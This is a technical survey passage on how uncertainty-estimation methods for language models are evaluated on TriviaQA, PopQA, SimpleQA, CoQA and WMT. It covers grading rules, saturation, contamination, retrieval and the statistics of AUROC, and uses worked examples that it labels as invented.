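Short reference answers make grading easy. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most references in common question answering datasets have only one or two words, so simple string matching can grade many answers. Language models also grade such answers well. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with a human annotator on 98% of sampled answers to questions with a single correct answer. Long answers are harder to grade, and *MAQA* (2024), a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, mostly uses short ones because the correctness of a long answer can be vague.

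Models also make enough errors on these datasets to study. OPT-30B, the largest model Kuhn and colleagues ran, answered 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of the CoQA questions correctly. With 8,000 questions in each set, that leaves about 3,950 errors on TriviaQA and 1,400 on CoQA, which is enough to estimate AUROC precisely. A much harder test might have left too few correct answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues mention that part of the appeal of question answering is that it doesn't demand much of the model.

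These datasets are also convenient, because anyone can download them and Vashurin and colleagues provide them in a form ready for their library. A researcher with a new method wants earlier results to compare it with, and TriviaQA has more of these than any other dataset in the survey by Devic and colleagues.

### Where habit has taken over

Those earlier results are less comparable than the shared dataset name suggests, because the papers use different questions and different graders. Kuhn and colleagues use 8,000 TriviaQA questions from the training split, while Vashurin and colleagues use at most 2,000 from the test split. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) uses the first 1,000 from the development data, *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) a random 5,000, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) a random 3,000. An AUROC from one of these papers can't be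 compared directly with an AUROC from another, so careful researchers rerun the older methods themselves, as *Clustered Self-Assessment* does with twelve. Researchers who do this could use any dataset with a suitable grader, and they need the published figures mainly to check that the older methods still behave as expected.

Models also make fewer errors on these datasets than they used to. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) describe most earlier evaluations as using datasets that have short answers and are saturated, meaning that models get little wrong on them. Researchers can still find errors by running small models, but their results then apply to small models.

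Devic and colleagues object on different grounds. For each of the 22 datasets that at least two of their surveyed papers used, they asked whether it is connected to a real task, whether its inputs look like real requests, whether people find it hard, and whether a bad decision would do harm. None of the datasets involves translation or summarisation. Only six were connected to a real task. Only two, Natural Questions and a variant of it, passed the first three tests, and none passed the fourth.

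TriviaQA failed the first test. People do ask chatbots factual questions, but Devic and colleagues consider TriviaQA's questions too niche, because the people most likely to need the answers are quiz contestants, for whom using a chatbot would be cheating. They add that factual questions made up only 6.3% of the requests in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

This is a serious problem for papers that claim to help users, which are the ones they surveyed. It matters less if the aim is to learn whether a score rises when a model lacks a fact, since obscure trivia is a good source of such facts. But researchers often choose TriviaQA without saying which aim they have. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, from November 2026, describes TriviaQA, MMLU and PopQA as standard benchmarks used extensively in earlier work. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty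 Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) again uses TriviaQA and CoQA, and its third dataset is HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

### What the set leaves out

The longest references in the four datasets average about 34 tokens, while GSM8K's worked solutions average 129. Müller and colleagues show that researchers can test long answers like these without grading every sentence. They collected 685,000 long responses to multiple-choice and arithmetic questions from seven datasets, mostly in science. Each response includes the model's reasoning, but a program needs to check only the final choice or number.

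Code can also be graded exactly, by running it. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) and Ou and colleagues both use HumanEval, a set of Python problems with tests that the model's code must pass. But it has only 164 problems, so AUROC estimates are less precise than on larger datasets. If a model solves half the problems and a method's AUROC is 0.80, the standard error is about 0.035, compared with 0.01 for 2,000 questions at the same accuracy.

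The two question answering datasets are also of little use for testing uncertainty estimates on questions with more than one good answer. Devic and colleagues found that only one of their 22 datasets, AmbigQA, deliberately includes such uncertainty. MAQA partly fills this gap, and *Why Don't You Know?* separately tests questions with one answer, questions with several answers and ambiguous questions. Inputs in WMT and XSum have many acceptable outputs, but the datasets usually supply only one reference per input, so a model may get a low grade just for producing a different acceptable output.

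None of the four datasets includes incomplete user requests. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI agents, argues that uncertainty research should study such requests, for which a follow-up question may be the useful response.

### Choosing datasets to fit a claim

1. Write down the claim, including the task and the kind of error. "This score detects facts the model doesn't know" calls for TriviaQA or something like it. "This score finds bad translations" calls for WMT, and "this score works on generated text" calls for several tasks, with separate results for each.

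2. Add a dataset on which the explanation predicts a different result. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* does this well. Its method looks at how a model draws on the text in front of it, so it uses three datasets with the answer in the supplied text, including CoQA, and TriviaQA without any text as a control.

3. Run the model on a few hundred inputs and count the right and wrong outputs. If 10% are wrong, a test set of 2,000 will contain about 200 errors, which gives a standard error of between 0.01 and 0.02 at an AUROC of 0.80. If the methods are likely to differ by less than that, use more inputs or a harder dataset.

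4. Check the grader by hand on outputs from every model and every type of question. *Why Don't You Know?* used 50 for each combination.

5. If the claim is about helping users, include requests from the intended use, or at least a dataset that passes the first three tests of Devic and colleagues.

6. Keep one familiar dataset, and copy its split, prompt and grader exactly from a published study. If MSP or semantic entropy then gives a very different result from the published one for the same model, look for a bug before testing anything new.

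## TriviaQA: recalling facts without a source text

TriviaQA is a collection of about 96,000 quiz questions with short answers. It began as a reading test, but uncertainty researchers use it to check whether a model's uncertainty score rises when the model lacks a fact.

For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) wanted questions that people had written without a source text, so they took questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They then ran each question through a web search, added the Wikipedia articles on the people and things it mentions, and threw out every document that lacked the answer. This left about six documents per question, averaging 2,900 words each. The task was to find the answer in these documents. The best system they tried got 40% right, and a human annotator got about 80%.

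Uncertainty studies usually drop TriviaQA's documents, which makes the test "closed-book". Farquhar and colleagues did so because recent models got too many questions right with the documents, leaving too few errors to study. Without a document to misread, a model can only use what it retained from training, so a wrong answer usually points to a missing or mistaken fact.

### The usual set-up

Kuhn and colleagues put ten solved examples in the prompt, followed by the new question in the same format. In one example, the question is which Oscar-nominated film had "You Sexy Thing" as its theme song, and the answer is *The Full Monty*. The examples show the model that it should give a short answer, and the researchers couldn't get accurate answers without them. The models tended to write more questions after answering, so Kuhn and colleagues cut off everything after the answer. For each question,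 they generated one answer to grade and ten samples to measure uncertainty.

The dataset often accepts several names for the same answer. Joshi and colleagues found that 93% of a sample of 200 answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. When an answer is a Wikipedia title, they also accept the alternative names (aliases) that Wikipedia lists, so "USA" can match "United States". Answers that are numbers or other phrases have only one accepted form.

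The matching rule made little difference to Kuhn and colleagues' uncertainty results. When they required an exact match instead of a moderate overlap in words, the measured accuracy of OPT-30B fell from 50.6% to 39.4%, but the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.828 under both rules.

### Known, guessed and confidently wrong

Such short answers can be reworded in few ways, so if ten samples differ, they usually name different people or places. OPT-30B gave an average of 1.89 distinct meanings in ten samples when its graded answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

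The table shows how this works on three TriviaQA questions. The questions and references are real, but the samples and probabilities are invented. The MSP scores assume that the model gave its graded answers probabilities of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.95.

| Question | Reference | Ten samples | Graded answer | MSP | Semantic entropy | DegMat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*? | Jack Higgins | Jack Higgins 8, Higgins 2 | Jack Higgins (right) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
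| What was Truman Capote's last name before his stepfather adopted him? | Persons | Garcia 4, Persons 3, Streckfus 2, Faulk 1 | Garcia (wrong) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.70 |
| Who won the Best Actor Oscar for *The Philadelphia Story*? | James Stewart | Cary Grant 10 | Cary Grant (wrong) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The model correctly names Higgins as the author of *The Eagle Has Landed*, and the two forms of his name fall into one meaning group. Its answer about Capote is a guess, and all three uncertainty scores are high. The model wrongly connects Cary Grant with the Oscar for *The Philadelphia Story*, an easy mistake for a model to make because he did star in the film. Semantic entropy and DegMat are the same for this error as for the correct answer about Higgins, and the MSP uncertainty score is lower for the error.

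No other measure of agreement would help, and drawing a hundred samples would only repeat "Cary Grant". A higher sampling temperature might occasionally produce "James Stewart", but it would also produce wrong authors for *The Eagle Has Landed*. P(True) has a slightly better chance, because a model sometimes classifies its own wrong answer as false when the answer is included in the prompt, but it is still the same model that made the mistake.

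Reliably catching such errors requires information from outside the model, such as a document, graded examples or a second model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* describes work by Xue and colleagues that compares one model's answer with another's. This helped even when the second model was weaker, but it can't help when both models have learned the same misconception.

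Farquhar and colleagues reserve the word "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. They designed semantic entropy to catch only these. AUROC counts every error, however, so confident errors limit how high it can go. If a share f of the wrong answers get scores just like those of right answers, and the method's AUROC on the other errors is A, then

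overall AUROC = (1 − f) × A + f × 0.5

With f = 0.3, even a method that detects every other error perfectly reaches only 0.85.

### What semantic entropy scored, and what happened later

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 with the largest model, compared with 0.80 for length-normalised entropy, which uses the same samples without grouping them by meaning. Semantic entropy's advantage grew with model size. P(True) did far worse than either, although its prompt had room for only ten worked examples, half as many as in the original method.

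Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main results are averages over TriviaQA and four other datasets, with 400 test questions from each. In these results, grouping answers by meaning had a much larger lead over entropy without grouping, at 0.10 instead of 0.03. One likely reason is that they asked for complete sentences, which a model can word in many more ways than a name, so grouping corrects for more variation in wording.

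More recently, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) got a very different result in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. On average across OLMo, Phi-4 and two Llama models, semantic entropy was barely better than guessing on TriviaQA, and P(True) was the best method.

| Method | Kuhn and colleagues: TriviaQA, OPT-30B | Farquhar and colleagues: five datasets, six models | Grünefeld and colleagues: TriviaQA, four models |
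|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | much lower | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Supervised probe | – | 0.69 | – |

Some recent studies get useful uncertainty scores from repeated samples on TriviaQA. *A Systematic Evaluation* asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to state its confidence and got an AUROC of 0.74 from one answer and 0.84 from five combined. Ou and colleagues found DegMat and its eigenvalue-based relative the best methods overall on a set of tests that included TriviaQA. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that on factual recall a model may be equally confident in its right and wrong answers, which would make most errors like the Cary Grant one. Given the other results, this can't be true of TriviaQA in general. The difference must come partly from the models and the set-up, so an AUROC for "semantic entropy on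 TriviaQA" is hard to interpret without knowing both.

The change in P(True) is easier to explain. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and the OPT models of 2022 were not trained as assistants, which probably made them poor judges of their own answers.

### Missing aliases, old answers and contamination

Joshi and colleagues checked 100 answers from their best system that had been marked wrong. Three were valid but missing from the list of accepted answers, and in three other cases the reference was wrong. Another twelve were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". An LLM judge will usually accept an unlisted alias, but it can't detect a wrong reference if it relies on the one it is given.

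Some answers depend on when the quiz took place. A few questions use phrases like "this year", which Joshi and colleagues told their human annotator to ignore. Ignoring them is reasonable when a document supplies the context, but a closed-book model cannot tell which year the question means. Even without such a phrase, the answer to a question about a record or an office-holder can change. If a model confidently gives the new answer, it is marked wrong, and its low uncertainty score is counted as a mistake too.

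Contamination, where a model saw the test questions and answers during training, is likely with TriviaQA. Joshi and colleagues took the questions from public websites, and when they searched for documents they had to filter out trivia sites and any page with "trivia", "question" or "answer" in its address. The dataset has also been online since 2017. Models trained on large amounts of web text have therefore had many chances to see these questions next to their answers, though this doesn't prove that any particular model memorised them. The risk is greater for studies that take questions from the training split, as Kuhn and colleagues did, because a developer may have trained a newer model on exactly those questions.

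Memorised questions can make an uncertainty method look better than it is. The model gives the right answer every time, so its sampled answers agree and the uncertainty score is correctly low. When a user asks about the same fact in different words, the model may be less reliable and the score less informative.

### What high accuracy does to the test

*A Systematic Evaluation* ran four models on 500 TriviaQA questions each, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The results below are for the simplest form of verbalised confidence, where the model reasons, answers and states how sure it is. The two columns on constant confidence are calculated from the accuracies.

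| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE if every confidence were 0.95 | MSE | MSE if every confidence equalled the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The strongest models of late 2026 are more capable than any of these, so they probably make even fewer errors.

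Measured by ECE, stated confidence is terrible for Qwen3-4B and good for GPT-5-mini. Most of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, because claiming near-certainty does little harm to ECE when a model is nearly always right. Assigning 95% confidence to every answer would give almost the same ECE as stated confidence for each of the four models. The AUROC hardly changes between Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V3.2, and DeepSeek-V3.2's MSE of 0.09 is only slightly better than that of a constant confidence score.

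A model with 89% accuracy makes only about 55 errors on 500 questions, so an AUROC near 0.80 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Using more questions would reduce the standard error but not the share of apparent errors caused by wrong reference answers, which grows as models improve.

A rough calculation suggests that wrong reference answers lower measured AUROC more for stronger models. The system that Joshi and colleagues examined got 60% of the questions wrong, and 3% of those errors came from wrong references, so about 1.8% of all questions were affected. A model that knows the true answers to these questions is marked wrong on them. They make up about 4% of the errors of a weaker model marked wrong on 50% of all questions, and about a sixth of the errors of a stronger model marked wrong on 11%. The model's uncertainty scores on these questions will look like those for any right answer,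 so the formula for confident errors applies. A method with a true AUROC of 0.85 would have a measured AUROC of 0.84 on the weaker model and 0.79 on the stronger one. The estimate rests on three bad references in a sample of 100, so the real effect could easily be half or twice as large.

To test stronger models, researchers need facts that are harder to recall.

### PopQA and SimpleQA

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, mostly about things that few people look up. Each question puts a fact from Wikidata, a public database, into a fixed template. There are 16 templates, one for each kind of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. PopQA measures a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 got 19% right and a much smaller model with 20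 billion parameters got 16%, so size helped little with obscure facts. Newer models may do better.

Researchers can use the fame measure, which TriviaQA lacks, to check whether uncertainty rises as subjects get more obscure. They can also use fame as a baseline. For the strongest GPT-3 model, the logarithm of page views had a correlation of about 0.4 with being right, so an uncertainty score that requires ten samples should do better than a page-view count, which requires none.

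However, a drawback of PopQA's templates is that a model can guess some answers, such as someone's nationality from their name. Models also often give the most common answer when there are few options, such as "red" for a colour. The samples then agree even though the model doesn't know the fact, and some of these guesses are right.

SimpleQA instead uses human-written questions selected for being hard for models. For *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had annotators write questions with a single answer that wouldn't change over time. The annotators saw responses from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one response was wrong. A second annotator then had to reach the same answer independently. This left 4,326 questions, and a check of 1,000 of them suggested that about 3% still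 had problems.

On SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o answered 38% of questions correctly and o1-preview, the best model tested, 43%. Newer models may make fewer errors. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of false statements by language models, describes TriviaQA as saturated and SimpleQA as a possible replacement.

Wei and colleagues also tested calibration. When they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, accuracy was consistently well below the stated figure. They then asked each question 100 times and measured agreement, the share of responses that gave the most common answer. For every model, the most common answer was right more often when agreement was higher, even though the questions had been picked for their difficulty. For o1-preview, agreement and accuracy were roughly equal.

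The selection of questions for SimpleQA removed those that all four responses got right, which are probably the easiest for a consistency method to rank as safe. The same method may therefore have a lower AUROC on SimpleQA than on ordinary questions, especially for models similar to those used in the selection.

Researchers also have to decide how to score refusals. SimpleQA has a separate grade, "not attempted", for responses such as "I don't know". Claude 3 Haiku left 75% of the questions unattempted and GPT-4o only 1%, so AUROC calculated from attempted answers alone covers a quarter of the questions for Claude 3 Haiku and nearly all of them for GPT-4o. Counting refusals as wrong keeps the questions the same, but a method can then do well just by recognising the words "I don't know". When comparing uncertainty scores across models, it's fairer to prompt each model to give its best guess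 and report how many refusals remain.

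## CoQA: answering questions about a passage in a conversation

CoQA contains about 127,000 questions and answers from conversations about 8,399 short passages. The prompt includes the passage, so CoQA tests whether an uncertainty score rises when the model misreads a fact it was given, whereas TriviaQA tests whether the score rises when the model lacks the fact.

Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) built *CoQA* by pairing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, one to ask questions about a passage and one to answer them. The passages average 271 words and come from children's stories, literature, school English exams, news, Wikipedia, Reddit and science articles (the last two only in the test set). Questioners got a warning when they typed a word from the passage, so they tended to paraphrase. Answerers had to highlight the evidence, then edit it into a natural reply. About two thirds of the answers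 still appear word for word in the passage, and a fifth are just "yes" or "no".

A conversation has about 15 questions, and most of them depend on earlier ones. In a sample of 150 questions, half used a word such as "he" or "it" for something already mentioned, and another fifth relied on earlier turns without such a word, as in "Where?" Reddy and colleagues gave people 300 questions of one or two words and graded the answers by F1, which combines the share of the answer's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the answer. People scored 19.9 out of 100 without the earlier turns, 79.8 with the previous turn and 86.4 with all the earlier turns.

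Each development and test question has four reference answers, the original and three collected later. People score an F1 of 89.8 on the development set and 88.8 on the test set. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between these scores and 100, so a model with an F1 of 89 performs about as well as people and hasn't necessarily got a tenth of the questions wrong.

### Three right answers to one question

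Some CoQA errors come from misreading the passage or losing track of who "he" is. Other answers are right but counted as errors because they take an unexpected form. In one conversation, the questioner asks who had a birthday (Jessica), how old she would be (80) and then "Did she plan to have any visitors?" The reference answer is "Yes", and the passage mentions that her granddaughter Annie was coming over.

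The table compares three correct answers, using invented probabilities. Each word, comma or end-of-answer marker counts as one token. After "Yes", the model is equally likely to stop or to add a comma, and it always stops after either of the two longer answers.

| Answer | Sequence probability | MSP score | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Meaning group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.60 | yes | 1.0 | A |
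| Yes, she did | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.32 | 0.68 | no | 0.5 | A |
| Her granddaughter Annie was coming over | 0.1 × 0.8⁵ = 0.03 | 0.97 | no | 0 | B |

"Yes, she did" passes with a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 but fails with a threshold of 0.5. The sentence about Annie fails under every rule in the table. It also has the highest MSP score, so MSP gets undeserved credit for flagging it.

Semantic entropy handles the second answer well but the third badly. Suppose ten samples contain "Yes" five times, "Yes, she did" three times and the sentence about Annie twice. The first two forms entail each other, so they share a group. The sentence about Annie entails "Yes" but isn't entailed by it, so it gets its own group. With group shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.50, compared with 1.03 without grouping, but it should be zero because every sample is right.

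The entailment model's input also excludes the passage, so if the question is "Who?", nothing in the input shows that "Annie" and "her granddaughter" are the same person.

### Set-up choices that change the results

The prompt for each question includes the earlier questions and their answers, which can be either the reference answers or the model's own. Kuhn and colleagues used the reference answers, as Reddy and colleagues had done. A real chatbot has only its own earlier answers, so one mistake can cause several more.

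In a CoQA conversation, one wrong answer can lead to others if the model's own answers stay in the prompt. For example, in a conversation about the 2013 race for governor of Virginia, the questioner asks for the Democratic candidate (Terry McAuliffe), then "Who is his opponent?" (Ken Cuccinelli) and then "What party does he belong to?" (Republican). If the model wrongly names Cuccinelli as the Democrat, it may well name McAuliffe as the opponent and "Democrat" as his party. Both answers follow sensibly from the first mistake, so the model may be confident in them, but neither matches the reference answer.

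Reference answers avoid this and are the better default for comparing uncertainty methods. They also keep the conversation coherent, because the questioner wrote each question in response to the original answers. If the answerer had replied "a Republican candidate" when asked about the opponent, the questioner would not have asked for his party. But results with reference answers probably overstate how well a score would work in a live chat. Reference answers also show the model what a short answer looks like, except on the first question, which has no earlier answers before it.

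Researchers also have to decide where an output ends. As on TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues used markers such as "Q:" to cut off any further questions the model invented. Vashurin and colleagues limit outputs to a length that covers 99% of the training references. If invented questions stay in, MSP partly measures how predictable those questions are. The score also depends on whether the end marker is counted. In the Jessica example, "Yes" has a probability of 0.40 with the marker and 0.80 without it, so the MSP score drops from 0.60 to 0.20 when the marker is left out.

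The score also depends on how the four references are used. People answered the question "Did Jenny like her new room?" with both "yes" and "she loved it". If three of the references are "yes", one is "she loved it", and the model answers "she loved it", its F1 is 0 when only a "yes" reference counts and 1 when the best match among all four counts. Reddy and colleagues leave out each reference in turn, take the best match among the other three and average the four results, which gives 0.75. They do this to score models and people the same way, since a person's answer can only be compared with the other three.

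### Resampling whole conversations

The development set has 500 conversations and about 8,000 questions, or 16 per conversation. A confusing passage can cause several errors at once, so 8,000 CoQA questions contain less information than 8,000 unrelated ones. For accuracy, the usual correction multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of questions per conversation and ρ is the correlation between the marks of two answers from the same conversation.

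For a model that gets 82% of questions right, the standard error would be 0.43 percentage points if the questions were independent. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is √2.5, or 1.58, and the standard error is 0.68 points. If every conversation were entirely right or entirely wrong, the multiplier would be 4 and the standard error would be 1.7 points, the same as for 500 independent questions.

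The standard error also depends on how researchers pick a smaller test set. With the same correlation of 0.1, a set of 2,000 questions has a standard error of 0.98 points if it contains four from each of the 500 conversations, and 1.36 if it contains all the questions from 125 conversations.

AUROC has no such simple correction, but the bootstrap works if it draws conversations instead of questions. Each resample contains 500 conversations drawn with replacement, along with all their questions. If a conversation is drawn twice, its questions are counted twice.

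### What Kuhn and colleagues found

The 2023 results for OPT-30B are mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the grading rule matters on CoQA.

| An answer is right if | Accuracy | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, length-normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L is above 0.3 | 82% | 0.767 | 0.753 |
| ROUGE-L is above 0.5 | 77% | 0.738 | 0.729 |
| it matches exactly | 65% | 0.675 | 0.673 |

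Requiring an exact match lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.09 on CoQA, nearly eliminating the method's lead, but left it unchanged on TriviaQA. Exact matching counts 35% of the CoQA answers as wrong, and half of those are correct under the loosest rule. Many of these are presumably answers like "Yes, she did", for which a low uncertainty score is appropriate.

The loosest rule is also unreliable. Kuhn and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand and agreed with the program on 89% of them, compared with 96% on TriviaQA. The 11% disagreement is large given that the program marks only 18% of answers wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues later found that LLM judges and word-overlap rules also rank uncertainty methods differently on CoQA.

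Even with the loosest rule, semantic entropy's AUROC was only 0.014 higher than that of length-normalised entropy. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives each AUROC a standard error of 0.006 to 0.008, and resampling by conversation would probably give a larger one. Testing whether the difference is real would require bootstrapping it by resampling whole conversations.

Semantic entropy depends on variation in meaning among sampled answers, and there is less of it on CoQA than on TriviaQA. Ten samples contained an average of 1.27 distinct meanings when the graded answer was right and 1.77 when it was wrong. Using only the number of meanings to predict whether the answer was right gave an AUROC of 0.66. Length normalisation made no difference on TriviaQA but had a large effect on CoQA, which mixes one-word answers with longer ones. At a high sampling temperature of 1.5, many samples were nonsensical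 strings of words from the passage, the grouping of samples by meaning was right only 61% of the time, and length-normalised entropy did better than semantic entropy.

### When the supplied text may be wrong

CoQA always supplies the right passage, and only 1.3% of its questions can't be answered from that passage. Many current systems instead use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents and adds them to the prompt. The documents may be irrelevant, and even relevant ones don't always help. In *URAG* (2026), a benchmark of such systems, one retrieval method raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 69% on scientific claims but lowered it from 88% to 86% on a coding task.

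A useful uncertainty score should therefore fall when the document supports the answer and not otherwise. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested this on TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions by adding either the right document or a random one. The average DegMat scores on PopQA were:

| Model | No document | Random document | Right document |
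|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

For Mistral, a random document lowered the score almost as much as the right one. Part of the drop may come from the prompts, because the prompt with a document included an instruction to use at most ten tokens and the prompt without one had no limit. Shorter answers leave less room for samples to differ. On TriviaQA, however, one entropy score rose when the document was irrelevant.

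The prompts can't fully explain the results for harder cases, where a good uncertainty score should still rise. When Llama 2 kept a wrong answer on PopQA although the retrieved document contradicted it, the average DegMat score fell from 0.29 to 0.10. When it switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the score fell from 0.32 to 0.13. If developers set an app's threshold without documents, the app would accept many more of these errors once they added retrieval.

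The older methods still rank answers better than chance in most tests with supplied text. The table gives the range of AUROC over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The TriviaQA and RefuNQ results come from *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* by Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), who supplied five retrieved passages. The RefuNQ questions are about things that don't exist. The other results come from *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* by Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), who used questions about research papers (Qasper), Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA) and long stories (NarrativeQA).

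| Dataset | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | P(True) | New method trained on graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.68–0.80 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.75–0.88 | 0.78–0.82 |
| RefuNQ | 0.51–0.62 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.62–0.68 | 0.80–0.82 |
| Qasper | 0.67–0.70 | 0.67–0.70 | – | 0.73–0.76 |
| HotpotQA | 0.59–0.70 | 0.65–0.69 | – | 0.71–0.78 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.65–0.73 | 0.70–0.75 | – | 0.65–0.74 |

Semantic entropy performs reasonably well when the passages usually contain the answer, but much worse on RefuNQ, where no passage can contain it. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata suspect that models answer these unanswerable questions confidently and then fail to detect the mistake when prompted to check their answers.

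Their own method uses the passages instead of the answers to estimate confidence. They train a small model to predict how useful a passage is to the main model, based on whether the main model answers correctly with that passage and whether the passage entails the answer. The confidence is the highest predicted usefulness among the five passages. The small model needs graded questions for each dataset and each main model, so part of the method's lead comes from information that semantic entropy doesn't use.

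Bakman and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the model's hidden states. They run the model on the same question twice, once with the instruction "look at the context" and once with "use your own knowledge", and use the differences between the hidden states to find a direction that represents reliance on the text. They find directions for understanding the text and for honesty in a similar way, then fit weights for the three on 256 graded answers. The method did worst with Mistral on NarrativeQA, where 13% of the inputs were longer than the model's context window.

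Soudani and colleagues instead correct an existing score U. In their best version, the corrected score is

(1.20 − 0.05 × E − 0.05 × R₁ − 0.90 × R₂) × U

where E is the agreement between the answers without and with the document, and R₁ and R₂ are the document's support for each of them, all between 0 and 1. If the answer stays the same, full support multiplies U by 0.20 and no support multiplies it by 1.15. Nearly all of the correction therefore comes from checking the final answer against the document. For Llama 2 with retrieved documents, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA.

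The correction assumes that the document is true. Because it multiplies the score, a score of zero stays zero even if the document contradicts the answer.

To test an uncertainty score for use with retrieval, researchers can adapt CoQA by pairing some questions with passages from other conversations. Accuracy should drop sharply on those questions. If the score doesn't rise as errors increase, it isn't ready for a system that sometimes retrieves the wrong text.

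## WMT: translation, where many outputs are acceptable

WMT is a yearly conference on machine translation. The W stands for "workshop", which it was from 2006 to 2015. Its main events are shared tasks, in which many teams run their systems on the same texts and the organisers compare the results. Each year the organisers build new test sets from recent texts, which the systems are unlikely to have seen in training, and afterwards they release everything, including human translations of the texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that the 2025 translation task covered 60 systems and 30 language pairs, and that professional annotators judged the translations for half of those pairs.

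Uncertainty researchers mostly reuse two test sets of news sentences, French–English from 2014 and German–English from 2019. Translation differs from TriviaQA and CoQA in two ways. Quality is a matter of degree, because a translation can be perfect, clumsy, slightly wrong or nonsense. Nearly every sentence also has many good translations, so samples can differ a lot without any of them being wrong.

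### Quality estimation

WMT also has a quality estimation task, in which a program predicts how good a translation is without seeing a reference. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give the example of "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" Depending on the version of the task, the program gives this translation a score, such as 25%, marks the wrong words, or corrects them.

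A quality estimate needs no reference translation, so it can be used as an uncertainty score by reversing its sign. The main difference from MSP and semantic entropy is that most quality estimators are separate models trained on human ratings, and they can score a translation from any system. MSP and semantic entropy use only what the translating model produces, apart from the small entailment model that semantic entropy uses to group samples.

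WMT ran this task separately from its metrics task, which uses references, until it merged the two in 2025. WMT (2026) offers references only as an optional input for some language pairs, and all of them are machine translations that people corrected or that a program selected and reviewed.

### Four translations of one sentence

A model might translate the German sentence "Der Minister lehnte den Vorschlag nicht ab" in the four ways below. The first three are good and the last reverses the meaning. The sequence probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

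| Translation | Average word overlap with the other three | Meaning group | Sequence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister did not reject the proposal | 0.36 | A | 0.14 | 1.32 |
| The minister didn't turn down the suggestion | 0.21 | A | 0.003 | 2.29 |
| The proposal was not rejected by the minister | 0.40 | A | 0.016 | 1.68 |
| The minister rejected the proposal | 0.42 | B | 0.10 | 1.58 |

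Word overlap is the number of distinct words that two translations share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. By this measure the reversed translation is the most typical of the four, because it uses the most common words and lacks only "not". The average overlap across all six pairs is 0.35. If the model had instead produced a fourth good translation, "The minister did not decline the suggestion", the average would be 0.33. The model would therefore look slightly more uncertain with four good translations than with three good ones and a serious error.

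Grouping by meaning works much better here. The groups contain 0.75 and 0.25 of the samples, so the semantic entropy is 0.56, compared with 1.39 if each wording counted separately. If each translation's confidence is its group's share, the good translations get 0.75 and the reversed one gets 0.25.

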